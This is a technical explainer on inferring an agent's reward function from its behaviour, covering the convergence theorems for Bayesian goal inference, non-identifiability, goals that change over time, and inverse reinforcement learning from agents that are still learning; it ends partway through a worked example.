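# Inferring the goals of an agent that is still learning or whose goals change

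## Why do guarantees about inferring a goal assume that it stays fixed?

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. Economists do this when they estimate what a firm or household values from its decisions, and AI researchers do it when they want a machine to learn a task from a demonstration. Some theorems in statistics guarantee that enough observation will settle questions of this sort, whatever the observer believed at the outset. When applied to goals in the usual way, these theorems assume that the agent has one goal throughout and already pursues it as well as it ever will. The assumption about skill is false for a child learning chess, and the assumption of a single goal may be false for a company under new owners.

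*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the formal problem to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer of optimal control could recover the coefficients of the cost function it minimizes. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell stated the version that most later work uses, *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). The task in IRL is to find the reward function an agent is optimizing, given its behavior, what it senses and a model of its environment.

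### Rewards, policies and noisy choices

A *reward function* represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each action in each situation. A *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each situation. After each action, the environment determines, with some randomness, which situation comes next. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, with each reward multiplied by a *discount factor* γ below 1 for every step of delay. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from the agent's behavior.

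Part of an action's worth lies in what it leads to. The *value* of action a in situation s, written Q(s,a), is therefore the reward for taking it plus the discounted reward that the agent can expect afterwards if it goes on acting well. A flawless agent would always take the action with the highest value. Real agents slip, so modelers often assume a softer rule, *Boltzmann-rational* choice:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

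Better actions are more probable under this rule, but no action has probability zero. The parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. The agent chooses at random when β = 0, and its behavior approaches that of the flawless agent as β grows.

Suppose an agent chooses again and again between two options, A and B, and nothing carries over from one choice to the next. The option it prefers is worth 1 more to it than the other, and β = 1. It then picks the preferred option with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%. An observer who knows all this, but not which option the agent prefers, can weigh the two hypotheses by Bayes' rule: after each choice, multiply the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to that choice. In logarithms the multiplication becomes addition. Every choice of A adds ln(0.73/0.27) = 1 to the log-odds that the agent prefers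 A, and every choice of B subtracts 1. (The unit is the *nat*, the natural-logarithm cousin of the bit.)

If the agent does prefer A, the average gain is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 nats per choice. An observer who began at 99 to 1 against the truth needs ln 99 ≈ 4.6 nats to reach even odds, which takes about ten choices on average. Luck can easily move the total by three nats either way over ten choices, so some observers will need twenty. By the hundredth choice the average total gain is 46 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 10²⁰, so the observer's starting odds hardly matter.

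Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same procedure for any number of situations and a continuous range of rewards. Their observer starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over reward functions, and turns it into a *posterior* by multiplying in the probability of each observed action. They state that this multiplication requires the agent to follow a stationary policy, one that changes neither with time nor with what the agent has seen and done, and not to take random actions in order to explore. An agent that has finished learning, which they give as an example, meets these conditions, but one that is still learning does not. Under a stationary policy, the fifth action and the five-hundredth come from the same rule, so both are evidence about the same unknown. Without that assumption, the observer may be combining evidence about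 two different policies as if it were about one.

### What the convergence theorems require

The example with A and B is a simple case of a result that Joseph Doob proved in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives three conditions for the result. A hidden parameter is drawn once from the observer's own prior. The observations are then drawn independently from a single distribution that depends on the parameter. The parameter is also *identifiable*, meaning that different values give different distributions. Under these conditions, with probability 1, the posterior concentrates in any neighborhood of the true value, however small, as observations accumulate.

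The theorem relies on the law of large numbers, by which the share of observations of each kind converges to its probability. An infinite record therefore reveals the distribution, and identifiability means that the distribution determines the parameter. Most of Miller's proof addresses whether this last step is mathematically well behaved. For the two-option agent, the share of A choices converges to 73% or 27%, depending on the agent's preference, so the share reveals the preference. This argument depends on there being fixed probabilities for the shares to converge to. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) calls this setup a "static latent model", in which the hidden quantity takes its value at the start and keeps it.

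Miller concedes that Doob's guarantee covers only a set of parameter values to which the prior gives probability 1. An observer who puts the whole prior on one value will stay there whatever happens, so the theorem is no help if that value is wrong. Miller replies that a sensible prior leaves fewer values uncovered. If the parameter consists of finitely many numbers and the prior spreads over all their possible values, the uncovered values take up zero volume, although nobody can say whether a given value is among them. With infinitely many numbers to estimate, the uncovered set can be large even for a prior that looks reasonable.

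That gap matters for goals because an observer who is certain that the goal never changes gives probability zero to every hypothesis in which it does, and no observed behavior can raise that probability. Doob's theorem also doesn't automatically carry over to observations that are not all drawn from one distribution. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) constructs a case in which the observations are independent but have different distributions, and the analogue of Doob's result fails.

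David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a different kind of theorem in 1962, about agreement between observers. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture in mathematical economics, explains it. Two observers, P and Q, watch the same stream of data, and each assigns probabilities to every possible course of the stream. If every event that P gives probability zero also has probability zero for Q, then Q assigns probability 1 to their forecasts converging, meaning that their largest disagreement about any future event shrinks to zero. If the condition holds in both directions, both observers expect their forecasts to converge.

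Disagreement between observers shrinks slowly in the lecture's simulations, partly because the measure includes disagreement about the whole infinite future. A skeptic starts out expecting a coin to land heads 11% of the time, and an optimist expects 89%. When the program draws the coin's true bias from the skeptic's prior, the largest disagreement between them, on a scale from 0 to 1, still averages 0.49 after 500 flips and 0.30 after 2,000. If the observers are dogmatic, with one certain that the chance of heads is 30% and the other certain that it is 75%, the disagreement stays at 1 forever.

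The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not assume a fixed parameter. The stream of observations may drift, cycle or jump, provided that neither observer has ruled out what the other thinks possible. The guarantee can therefore survive a change of goal, but it covers only forecasts of what the observers will see, and they never see the goal itself. It also requires a prior that allows for such changes, which a fixed-goal prior does not.

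### Rewards that behavior cannot separate

Doob's theorem requires an identifiable parameter, but a reward function is generally not identifiable, even if the agent never changes. In the extreme case, a constant reward makes every action optimal, so it fits any behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and then needed further criteria to choose one.

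Cao and colleagues work out exactly how large the set is for a Boltzmann-rational agent. Suppose that the observer knows the policy π perfectly, along with the environment, γ and β. Choose any function v whatever that assigns a number to each situation. There is then exactly one reward function that produces π and makes v(s) the agent's long-run prospects from situation s:

$$f(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a]$$

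The last term is the average of v over the situations s′ that may come next. Counting the free numbers makes the result plausible. With n situations and k actions, a reward function has n × k entries. A policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one per situation, which are the values of v. With ten situations and three actions, for example, the observer needs thirty numbers but learns only twenty.

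An action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and the policy reflects only the total. Someone who walks to the station every morning may like stations or may like where the train goes. *Reward shaping*, which practitioners use to speed up training, relies on the same ambiguity. It can give the agent extra reward for arriving at the station and subtract a matching amount (adjusted for the discount) when it leaves, without changing the agent's best policy.

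The two-option agent faces only one situation, so there is only one number the observer cannot determine, and it is harmless. The observer can find the difference in reward between A and B, but not the level of either. Finding the difference requires knowing β, which measures how reliable the agent is. A difference of 2 with β = 0.5 also gives 73%, so an observer who does not know β can recover only the product of β and the difference.

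Convergence therefore means that the posterior concentrates on the set of rewards that predict the behavior in question. Within that set, the data don't change the rewards' relative odds, which remain those of the prior. Two observers with different priors may come to agree on every forecast and still disagree permanently about what the agent wants. This disagreement may not matter while circumstances stay the same, but in a new environment, two rewards that had produced the same behavior may produce different behavior. Cao and colleagues point out that predicting behavior in changed circumstances is a main reason for wanting to know the reward.

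More varied data can help an observer identify an agent's reward function. If the observer sees the policy for one reward function under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, then at most one reward function fits both policies, up to an added constant. The two policies may come from two agents who share a goal, but more often they will probably come from one agent at two times. In that case, the guarantee assumes that the agent's goal did not change in between. If it did change, there may be no reward function that fits both policies, or there may be one that fits both but was never the agent's.

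### A preference that reverses

Suppose the two-option agent prefers A for its first 100 choices and B after that. The observer considers only "always prefers A" and "always prefers B", and starts at even odds. By the switch, it has gathered about 46 nats of evidence for A. Each later choice reduces that evidence by 0.46 nats on average, so the observer needs about 100 more choices to return to even odds, and about ten more after that to reach 99 to 1 in favor of B.

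In the meantime, the observer remains very confident in the wrong goal. Fifty choices after the switch, the log-odds are still near 23 nats, or ten billion to one, in favor of a preference that the agent has given up. The delay grows with the length of the earlier record. After 1,000 choices under the old preference, the observer would need about 1,000 under the new one to recognize the change. The observer's calculation follows correctly from the assumption that the goal is constant, which makes old choices exactly as informative as new ones. An observer who had given even a small probability to a switch would recover much sooner.

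If the preference reverses only once, the fixed-goal observer still arrives at B eventually, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem covers the case. A stream that starts under A and continues forever under B differs from a pure B stream in only 100 places. Because each choice is possible under either preference, this finite difference does not make possible anything the observer had ruled out. If the preference keeps switching back and forth, however, the stream differs from each pure stream in infinitely many places. A 1948 theorem by Shizuo Kakutani, which QuantEcon also presents, then implies that for each fixed-goal hypothesis, some set of infinite sequences has probability 1 under the actual process and probability 0 under that hypothesis. The observer's forecasts never merge with the true probabilities.

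What the observer comes to believe instead is the subject of Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Statisticians call a model *misspecified* when none of its hypotheses matches the process that generates the data. Berk showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior still closes in on something, a set that depends on the model, the prior and the real process. That set consists of the hypotheses with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth,

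$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

which is the average number of nats per observation by which the true distribution P outpredicts the hypothesis Q. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters.

Suppose now that the agent spends half its time preferring A and half preferring B, switching at random, and that the observer considers every possible fixed difference in reward between the two options. Over the whole record, the agent picks A half the time. A fixed preference for A or for B, at the original strength, fits the choices worse than the true distribution by 0.12 nats per choice. A fixed difference of zero matches that distribution exactly. The posterior therefore concentrates on indifference, and after 100 evenly divided choices, indifference is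 ahead of either of those preferences by about 160,000 to 1.

But the agent had a definite preference at every moment, as strong as in the original example. The inferred goal matches the long-run average, but it predicts 50% each time, when the correct figure is 73% or 27%. An observer using this goal to act on the agent's behalf would conclude that it doesn't matter which option the agent gets.

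If the preference switches in regular blocks instead, the record is no longer a series of draws from one distribution, and Berk's original result does not strictly apply. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) covers frequencies that keep changing and shows that the posterior follows whatever best fits the frequencies to date. With blocks of 100, the best-fitting difference is 1 in favor of A after the first block, 0 after the second, about 0.3 after the third and 0 again after the fourth. These swings shrink toward 0 as the record grows, but they would continue indefinitely if each block were twice as long as the one before.

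An observer who considers only "always A" and "always B" fares worse. When the agent divides its time equally between the two goals and switches at random, both hypotheses are equally far from the truth. Each choice moves the log-odds up or down by 1 nat with equal probability, so the total follows a random walk and is typically about 100 nats from zero after 10,000 choices. The observer will be almost certain of one goal, later almost certain of the other, and will never settle. Berk's paper gives an example of this general kind, in which the posterior stays within the limiting set but does not converge to any point in it. If the agent instead prefers A 60% of the time, the observer grows ever more certain of "always A", even though the agent prefers B the other 40% of the time. QuantEcon describes the general form of this mistake, in which nature draws afresh for each observation but the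 observer believes it drew only once.

### Skill, belief and reward

So far only the reward has changed, but other terms in the formula for Boltzmann-rational choice can change too. Ramachandran and Amir's model has separate terms for the agent's ability to pick high-value actions (which they write as α and others as β), how the environment works, and the reward. The model assumes that the agent knows how the environment works. Without that assumption, the environment term becomes the agent's *beliefs* about what its actions lead to. The policy depends on skill, beliefs and reward together, so a change in policy shows that at least one of them has changed.

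An agent chooses between box A, which holds apples, and box B, which holds pears, and it values an apple 1 point more than a pear. With β = 1 and full knowledge of the contents, it opens box A 73% of the time. All else equal, this rate drops to 62% if the agent is clumsier (β = 0.5), if it is only 75% sure where the apples are, or if it values an apple only half a point more than a pear. If somebody swaps the contents and the original agent finds out, it opens box A 27% of the time. An observer who records only which box the agent opens can't distinguish this from the reversal of preference described above.

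These changes weaken the guarantees in different ways. Ramachandran and Amir simulated a mild case of imperfect skill, in which agents learned by trial and error at a rate set to bring them reasonably close to the best policy without reaching it. The Bayesian method still treated the policy as stationary, and it came substantially closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. A constant imperfection therefore does little harm, as long as β allows for it. Steady improvement is harder to handle because early and late actions follow different policies, so the observer can't simply pool them. If only the agent's skill or beliefs change, there is still a single reward function to find, but the observer needs a model in which the way actions depend on that function shifts as the agent learns. If the reward itself changes, no single function is right for the whole record, and the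 observer has to ask what the goal was at a particular time.

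## How can a reward be recovered from an agent that is still learning?

As an agent learns, it changes its policy to favor actions that have brought it high reward. An observer who knows how the agent learns can therefore infer its reward function from these changes, even while the agent still behaves poorly.

### One step of a three-armed bandit

A *bandit* is a repeated choice among several options, or arms, in which one choice doesn't affect the rewards available at the next. Suppose three arms give rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5. The learner keeps one adjustable number θ for each arm and picks arm a with probability proportional to e^θ(a), a rule called a *softmax* policy. The three numbers start equal, so at first the learner picks each arm a third of the time and gets an average reward of 0.5.

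The learner improves by *gradient ascent*: it changes each parameter in proportion to the effect that a small increase in that parameter would have on its expected reward. For this policy, the change works out as

$$\Delta\theta(a) = \alpha\,\pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a) - \bar r\bigr),$$

where α is the step size and r̄ is the learner's current average reward. With α = 0.3, the first parameter moves by 0.3 × ⅓ × 0.5 = 0.05, the second by −0.05, and the third not at all.

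An observer who knows the step size and sees the parameters can reverse the calculation. Dividing each parameter's movement by 0.3 × ⅓ gives 0.5, −0.5 and 0, so the first arm's reward is half a point above the average, the second's is half a point below, and the third's is exactly average. This gives every difference in reward between the arms, but the level of the rewards remains unknown, as it did for the two-option agent.

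After this step the learner picks the arms 35.0%, 31.7% and 33.3% of the time, which is hardly better than chance. A flawless expert would pick the first arm every time. Its behavior would show that the first arm is best, but not whether the third pays more than the second. (A Boltzmann-rational expert would reveal the differences through its mistakes, provided that the observer knew β.)

The parameters are hard to estimate precisely because an observer usually sees only the learner's choices and has to work from how often it picks each arm. The step above changes the logarithm of the ratio between the first two probabilities by only 0.1. Even an observer who knows the starting policy exactly would need about 60,000 choices from the new policy to measure that change with a standard error of 10% of its size.

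### Inverting a policy improvement

In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) named the general problem and proposed a solution. In their example, Bob watches Alice learn a board game by playing against her grandfather, who is not an expert. Bob shares no language with either of them, but he wants to work out the rules and then beat them both.

Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner proceeds by *soft policy improvement*. It first works out the value of every action on the assumption that it will keep following its current policy π₁ afterwards. It then switches to a new policy:

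$$\pi_2(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)}$$

This is Boltzmann-rational choice, except that the values are calculated as if the learner will keep acting as it does now, rather than acting well. They also add a bonus to the reward at every later step, equal to 1/β times the *entropy* of the learner's policy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. A learner that repeats the improvement for long enough ends up with the best policy for reward and bonus combined.

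The inversion starts by taking logarithms. The quantity (1/β) ln π₂(a|s) equals the value of the action minus a number that depends only on the situation, so the new policy reveals the values up to one unknown number per situation. Subtracting the discounted value of what follows then leaves the immediate reward. The result is

$$\hat r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\Bigl[\ln \pi_2(a \mid s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, D\bigl(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s') \,\|\, \pi_2(\cdot \mid s')\bigr)\Bigr],$$

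where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term measures how strongly the new policy favors the action. The divergence is large in situations where the learner's old policy left much room for improvement. An action that leads to such a situation looked worse to the learner than its reward justified, because the learner expected to play badly there, and the second term adds the lost value back.

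The recovered reward equals the true one up to reward shaping. Jacq and colleagues prove that shaping leaves every soft policy improvement unchanged, whatever policy the learner starts from, so further observation can't remove this ambiguity. One number per situation remains undetermined, as Cao and colleagues found for an agent that has finished learning. Their formula is the special case of Jacq and colleagues' formula in which π₁ and π₂ are the same, so the divergence is zero. Under the exact model, a single improvement early in training narrows down the reward as far as the final policy would.

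An observer who knows that the reward depends only on the situation, not the action, can narrow down the reward further by looking for a reward of that kind and a shaping term that add up to r̂. If the environment is deterministic, this determines the reward up to a constant.

The assumption about the learner is strong, because the learner must know the exact value of every action in every situation and update its whole policy at once. In the three-armed bandit, one soft policy improvement with 1/β = 0.3 would take the learner from random choice to its final policy, which picks the first arm 82% of the time.

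Jacq and colleagues first tried the formula on a small grid world, a simulated board where the learner moves from cell to cell. The observer knew the learner's policies exactly. The learner's random starting policy scored −19.7, and one improvement raised the score to 0.72. An observer that optimized the reward recovered from these two policies scored 5.68, the maximum. Because the learner was built to follow the assumed rule, this test mainly confirms that the algebra is correct.

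Their second test was harder. The observer had to estimate each policy from 1,000 observed moves, and it assumed 1/β = 0.7 when the true figure was 0.3. In the exact formula, that mistake alone would only inflate the whole reward by a factor of 2.3. To combine several improvements, the observer looked for one reward function that came as close as possible to all the separately recovered ones, with a different shaping term allowed for each. The learners improved in four different ways:

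| How the learner improved | Improvements observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 ± 0.24 |
| Soft value iteration (updates estimated values directly) | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 ± 0.61 |
| Q-learning (adjusts estimated values by trial and error) | 50 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 3.65 ± 0.78 |
| Random steps toward the optimal policy | 10 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 3.95 ± 0.49 |

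The observer did better than the learner in every case except Q-learning, where it did slightly worse, by less than the spread across ten runs. The last row is weak evidence about real learners because Jacq and colleagues made those policies by blending the random policy with the optimal one, so every step moved toward the optimum by design.

Jacq and colleagues also tested simulated robots that learned by *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The observer watched part of the training, then trained on the reward it had recovered. On a scale where 0 is the learner's first observed policy and 1 is its last, the observer scored 1.54 with a robot arm (Reacher), 1.40 with a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) and 1.53 with a four-legged walker (Ant). It scored −0.99 with a one-legged robot (Hopper). Hopper often falls early in training, and they suspect the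 observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding, but they did not check.

The scores above 1 came from an observer that started with a copy of the learner's last observed behavior and then trained for thirty more rounds. Its gains show that the recovered reward was still useful for improving that behavior, but Jacq and colleagues do not report how much the learner would have improved with the same extra training.

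### Following the gradient

A learner often gets worse before it gets better, so *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) drops the requirement of steady improvement. It assumes only that the learner, like the bandit learner above, moves its policy parameters along the gradient of its expected reward. A step that is too large may lower the learner's performance, but the step's direction still gives information about the reward. The method is called LOGEL, for "Learning Observing a Gradient not-Expert Learner".

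LOGEL requires the observer to list in advance the *features* that the reward might depend on, such as the kind of ground under a robot or the energy it uses. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the weights ω are what the observer wants to find. The learner's expected reward over time is then the same weighted sum of the expected feature totals. Let G_t be the matrix that records how each feature total would respond to a small change in each policy parameter at step t. The learner's update is

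$$\Delta\theta_t = \alpha_t\, G_t\, \omega .$$

Each step supplies one linear equation per policy parameter, with the weights as the unknowns. The observer usually has more equations than unknowns, and picks the weights with the smallest total squared error:

$$\hat\omega = \Bigl(\sum_t \alpha_t^2\, G_t^{\top} G_t\Bigr)^{-1} \sum_t \alpha_t\, G_t^{\top} \Delta\theta_t$$

The inverse exists only if every change in the weights would have altered at least one step. The bandit with one feature per arm fails this condition, because raising all three rewards by the same amount leaves every step unchanged. For such cases, Ramponi and colleagues add a small penalty on large weights, which in the bandit would give weights of almost exactly 0.5, −0.5 and 0.

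Shaping causes the same problem in larger environments. A shaping reward adds the same expected total whatever the agent does, so it has no effect on the gradient. If the features are rich enough to express a shaping reward, the formula has no unique solution. LOGEL can thus return a single reward where Jacq and colleagues' method leaves a family of possible rewards, but the extra precision comes entirely from the observer's choice of features.

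In practice the observer sees neither the parameters nor the step sizes. Ramponi and colleagues begin with *behavioral cloning*, which fits a policy to each batch of observed actions by choosing the parameters that make those actions most probable. The differences between successive fits give estimates of Δθ_t, and the same batches give estimates of G_t. The observer then alternates between two calculations until the answers settle. It solves for the weights with the step sizes held fixed, and then for each step size with the weights held fixed:

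$$\hat\alpha_t = \max\Bigl(\varepsilon,\ \frac{g_t^{\top}\Delta\theta_t}{g_t^{\top} g_t}\Bigr), \qquad g_t = G_t\,\omega$$

Here ε is a small positive number that keeps every step size above zero.

### Unknown step sizes and finished learners

Unknown step sizes leave the scale of the reward undetermined. The weights and step sizes enter the update only as a product, so doubling every weight and halving every step size leaves the predicted learning history unchanged, however long it is. In the bandit, movements of 0.05, −0.05 and 0 fit a step size of 0.3 with rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5 as well as they fit a step size of 0.15 with rewards of 2, 0 and 1. The scale that the alternating calculation reaches depends on where it started. Ramponi and colleagues rescale both the true and the recovered weights before comparing them.

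The observer can still recover the proportions, so it learns that the third arm's reward is halfway between those of the other two. It also learns the direction, because ε rules out negative step sizes. If step sizes could be negative, a learner that pursues a reward would look the same as one that avoids the opposite reward. An observer can perform the task well without knowing the scale. However, it can't tell from the observations how much the agent cares about its goal, which it would need to know to weigh that goal against someone else's.

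A learner that has converged gives LOGEL no further information. Its parameters no longer change and its gradient g_t is zero, so the formula for the step size divides zero by zero. In the bandit, once the learner always picks the first arm, a small change in any parameter no longer affects its choice. The matrix G_t is then zero, and every reward satisfies the equation.

Evidence becomes scarce long before that point. While the learner in the bandit still chooses at random, an observer needs about 240,000 choices to measure the difference between the second and third arms with a standard error of 10%. Once the learner picks the first arm 98% of the time and each of the others 1%, the same precision takes about nine billion choices, because the learning step is smaller and the choices that would reveal it are rarer.

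Some policies can converge while G_t is not zero, for instance if they keep a fixed amount of randomness. In that case G_tω = 0 means that the features' effects cancel out at the learner's final policy. Earlier methods for inferring rewards from experts use this condition. However, further batches only repeat it, and weights of zero satisfy it as well as the true weights do.

### Error that more steps do not remove

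Ramponi and colleagues bound the distance between the true and the recovered weights when the observer knows the learner's policy parameters and step sizes but has to estimate the gradients. With high probability, the error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{M}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{dq\,\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log dq}{m}} + \sqrt{dq}\right).$$

There are d policy parameters, q features, m learning steps and n trajectories from each policy. M is an upper limit on the size of the gradients, λ is larger when the features' effects are easier to tell apart, and δ helps set the probability that the bound fails. More learning steps shrink only the first term in the last bracket, and shrinking both terms requires more trajectories per policy.

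A case with one feature shows where the permanent error comes from. Suppose the feature's true effect is g at every step, and the observer measures it with random errors whose variance is g²/4. The errors average out in the second sum of the least-squares formula, but the first sum squares them, and squared errors can't cancel because they are never negative. The estimate therefore settles at 1/(1 + ¼), or 80%, of the true weight, however many steps the observer adds. If the observer measures some features more accurately than others, the proportions between the weights will also be wrong.

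Ramponi and colleagues looked for this bias in a grid world whose five regions had reward weights of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. The observer knew the policy parameters. Its estimates came close to the true weights as it watched more trajectories for a single learning step (up to 50), or more learning steps (up to ten) with only five short trajectories from each policy. They concluded that the bias did not seem to matter in this experiment. But they had rescaled the weights first, which would hide any error that shrinks all the weights by the same proportion.

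The choice between more steps and more trajectories also matters if the learner's goal may change. Pooling many steps assumes that the reward stayed the same across all of them, whereas using more trajectories to measure one step accurately assumes only that it stayed the same during that step.

### Tests on other learners, and the reviewers' objections

In a second grid-world experiment, the observer also had to estimate the policies. It watched four learners, only one of which used an explicit policy gradient. Ramponi and colleagues report that LOGEL recovered the reward weights in all four cases. Jacq and colleagues' method failed with the gradient learner and needed more steps than LOGEL with two of the others. On simulated robots trained by PPO, which violates LOGEL's assumption about how the learner updates its policy, LOGEL found a useful reward for Hopper, where Jacq and colleagues'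 method had failed, but its reward for Reacher led to slower learning.

Ramponi and colleagues' appendix reports the actual weights from a preliminary driving experiment. A simulated car learned to enter a busy road, and its reward depended on time, jerky motion, harsh braking and crashes. After ten updates, the observer put 94.24% of the total weight on crashes and 4.01% on time, while the true figures were 99.80% and 0.17%. The observer correctly gave crashes the most weight, and Ramponi and colleagues call the two sets of weights quite similar. But a crash is as bad as nearly 600 time steps of delay under the true weights and about 24 under the recovered ones, so a car that followed the recovered reward could take risks that the original would not.

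NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published four reviews of it. The reviewers' most common complaint was that it lacked baseline comparisons with behavioral cloning, an IRL method designed for experts, and T-REX, which infers a reward from trajectories ranked from worse to better. One reviewer doubted that watching a learner had any clear advantage over applying ordinary IRL to the same data. Another pointed out that the robot experiments showed only that the recovered reward produced good performance, not that it was the learner's reward.

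The authors replied with another grid-world test, in which an IRL method designed for experts could not recover the correct weights from the learner's imperfect trajectories. They also added behavioral cloning and T-REX to the main text of the published paper. For T-REX, the observer ranked later trajectories above earlier ones. T-REX recovered a good reward for Hopper but not for Reacher, and behavioral cloning could only reproduce the last policy it had seen. Three of the four reviewers said they had raised their scores. One of them still thought that ordinary IRL or cloning might be hard to beat if the observer waited until the learner had finished, which the new grid-world test does not address.

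The reviewers also pointed out a strange result in the Hopper experiment, where a policy trained on the recovered reward outperformed the learner, which had trained on the true reward. The authors answered that the best reward for learning a task may differ from the true reward. If so, an observer can find a reward that works very well for learning the task without having found the learner's goal.

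### Nonlinear rewards

Choosing the right features in advance is hard, and an observer who leaves out something the learner cares about can't recover it. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network, which can represent nonlinear rewards. They still assume a gradient learner, and also that the observer knows its step size. The observer trains the network to assign rewards that would explain the changes in the learner's policy.

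Their second change concerns the estimation of those policies. A learner that updates after every episode follows each policy for one trajectory only, which is too little data for cloning. *Bundle behavioral cloning* groups B consecutive trajectories and fits a single policy to them all, as if the learner had not changed in between. Larger bundles reduce the noise but blur together policies that really differ. The bound on the squared error of the estimated policy reflects this:

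$$\frac{4}{BT}\,\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta} \;+\; \frac{4\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\kappa \;+\; 2\kappa^2, \qquad \kappa = (B-1)\,\epsilon$$

T is the number of actions in a trajectory, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. ϵ is the most the policy can change from one episode to the next, so κ is the most it can change within a bundle. The first term falls as bundles grow, and the other two rise.

The experiment used a 7 × 7 grid with a reward of 20 at the goal and penalties elsewhere. The learner trained for 5,000 episodes of 15 moves each, which the observer divided into 333 bundles of 15 episodes. A new policy trained on the recovered reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for the learner's own policy. The observer could make out the general shape of the reward from only the first 50 bundles, or 15% of the training. Its estimates varied most for the cells the learner rarely visited.

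The observer also did about as well when its copy of the learner's network had 8 or 24 hidden units instead of the correct 16. With 32 units the average fell to 46.9, so a poor guess about the learner's internal structure can worsen the observer's results.

The theoretical guarantee does not appear to cover this experiment. With γ = 0.999 and B = 15, the second term of the bound is about 56,000ϵ. The squared error can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if consecutive policies differ by less than about 0.00002. Even over 5,000 episodes, changes that small would add up to less than 0.1, which is probably too little to turn an untrained policy into a good one. The method still worked, though only on one small grid.

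### Several learners at once

When several agents learn in the same environment, each one's results depend on what the others do. *Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) extends soft policy improvement to this case, where every agent is both a learner and an observer. While the other agents' policies stay fixed, a learner can treat those agents as part of its environment, and the inversion formula applies much as before. It recovers the learner's reward averaged over the others' actions, again up to shaping.

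All the agents then update at the same time. Each has adapted to policies that the others are replacing, so an update may make its results worse. The inversion is still valid because it relies on how an agent computes its new policy, not on whether that policy is better.

Caliskan and colleagues tested two agents on a 3 × 3 grid, both rewarded for reaching the goal. In one version, both were also rewarded for keeping apart. In the other, one was rewarded for staying close and its partner for keeping its distance. The average correlation between recovered and true rewards was 0.54 in the first version and 0.44 in the second. Part of this correlation comes from the reward for reaching the goal, which both versions include. When they compared recovered rewards with the true rewards from the wrong version, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.32, compared with 0.55 and 0.47 for the right one. Correlation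 is also an imperfect test because a correct recovery that differs from the true reward by a shaping term could score poorly.

They also give observers a way to check an estimate without seeing the reward, and it works for a single learner too. The observer uses its estimate to predict the learner's next policy. If the logarithm of every predicted probability is within δ of the true value, the estimated reward is within δ(1 + γ)/β of the true one, up to shaping. The guarantee holds only if the learner uses soft policy improvement. If a prediction fails, the observer can't tell from the failure alone whether it has the wrong reward or the wrong idea of how the agent learns.

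## Does a learner reveal more about its goal than an expert?

In simulations, a learner sometimes reveals more about its goal than an expert does, and sometimes less. An expert does much the same thing every time, whereas a learner changes its behavior after seeing the results, and each change is evidence of how it judged them. But an observer can interpret those changes only if it knows roughly how the agent learns. If it mistakes a learner for an expert, its estimate of the goal can end up less accurate than its prior.

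### One simulated learner for each candidate reward

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, adapt Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to agents that are still learning. Their observer has a finite list of candidate reward functions and a prior over them. It also knows the agent's starting estimates and its learning rule, meaning how the agent chooses actions and how it revises its estimates after each trajectory (one attempt at the task from start to finish). The observer runs a separate simulated copy of the agent for every candidate reward, and processes each real trajectory in three steps:

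1. Update each candidate's probability by Bayes' rule, using the probability that its copy would have taken the agent's actions.
2. Work out which rewards the agent would have received along the trajectory if that candidate were the true reward.
3. Let each copy learn from those rewards.

The copies start out identical but soon learn different things from the same events. The agent's later choices then show which copy it resembles. Unlike the policy-inversion methods, this method runs the learning forward, so it can handle any learning rule the observer can simulate, provided the list of candidates is short enough.

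In Giles and Chan's simplest example, an agent chooses between two actions. Action A yields an apple with probability 1 − ε and a banana otherwise, and action B does the reverse. The observer watches two rounds, sees which fruit the agent gets, and wants to know which it prefers.

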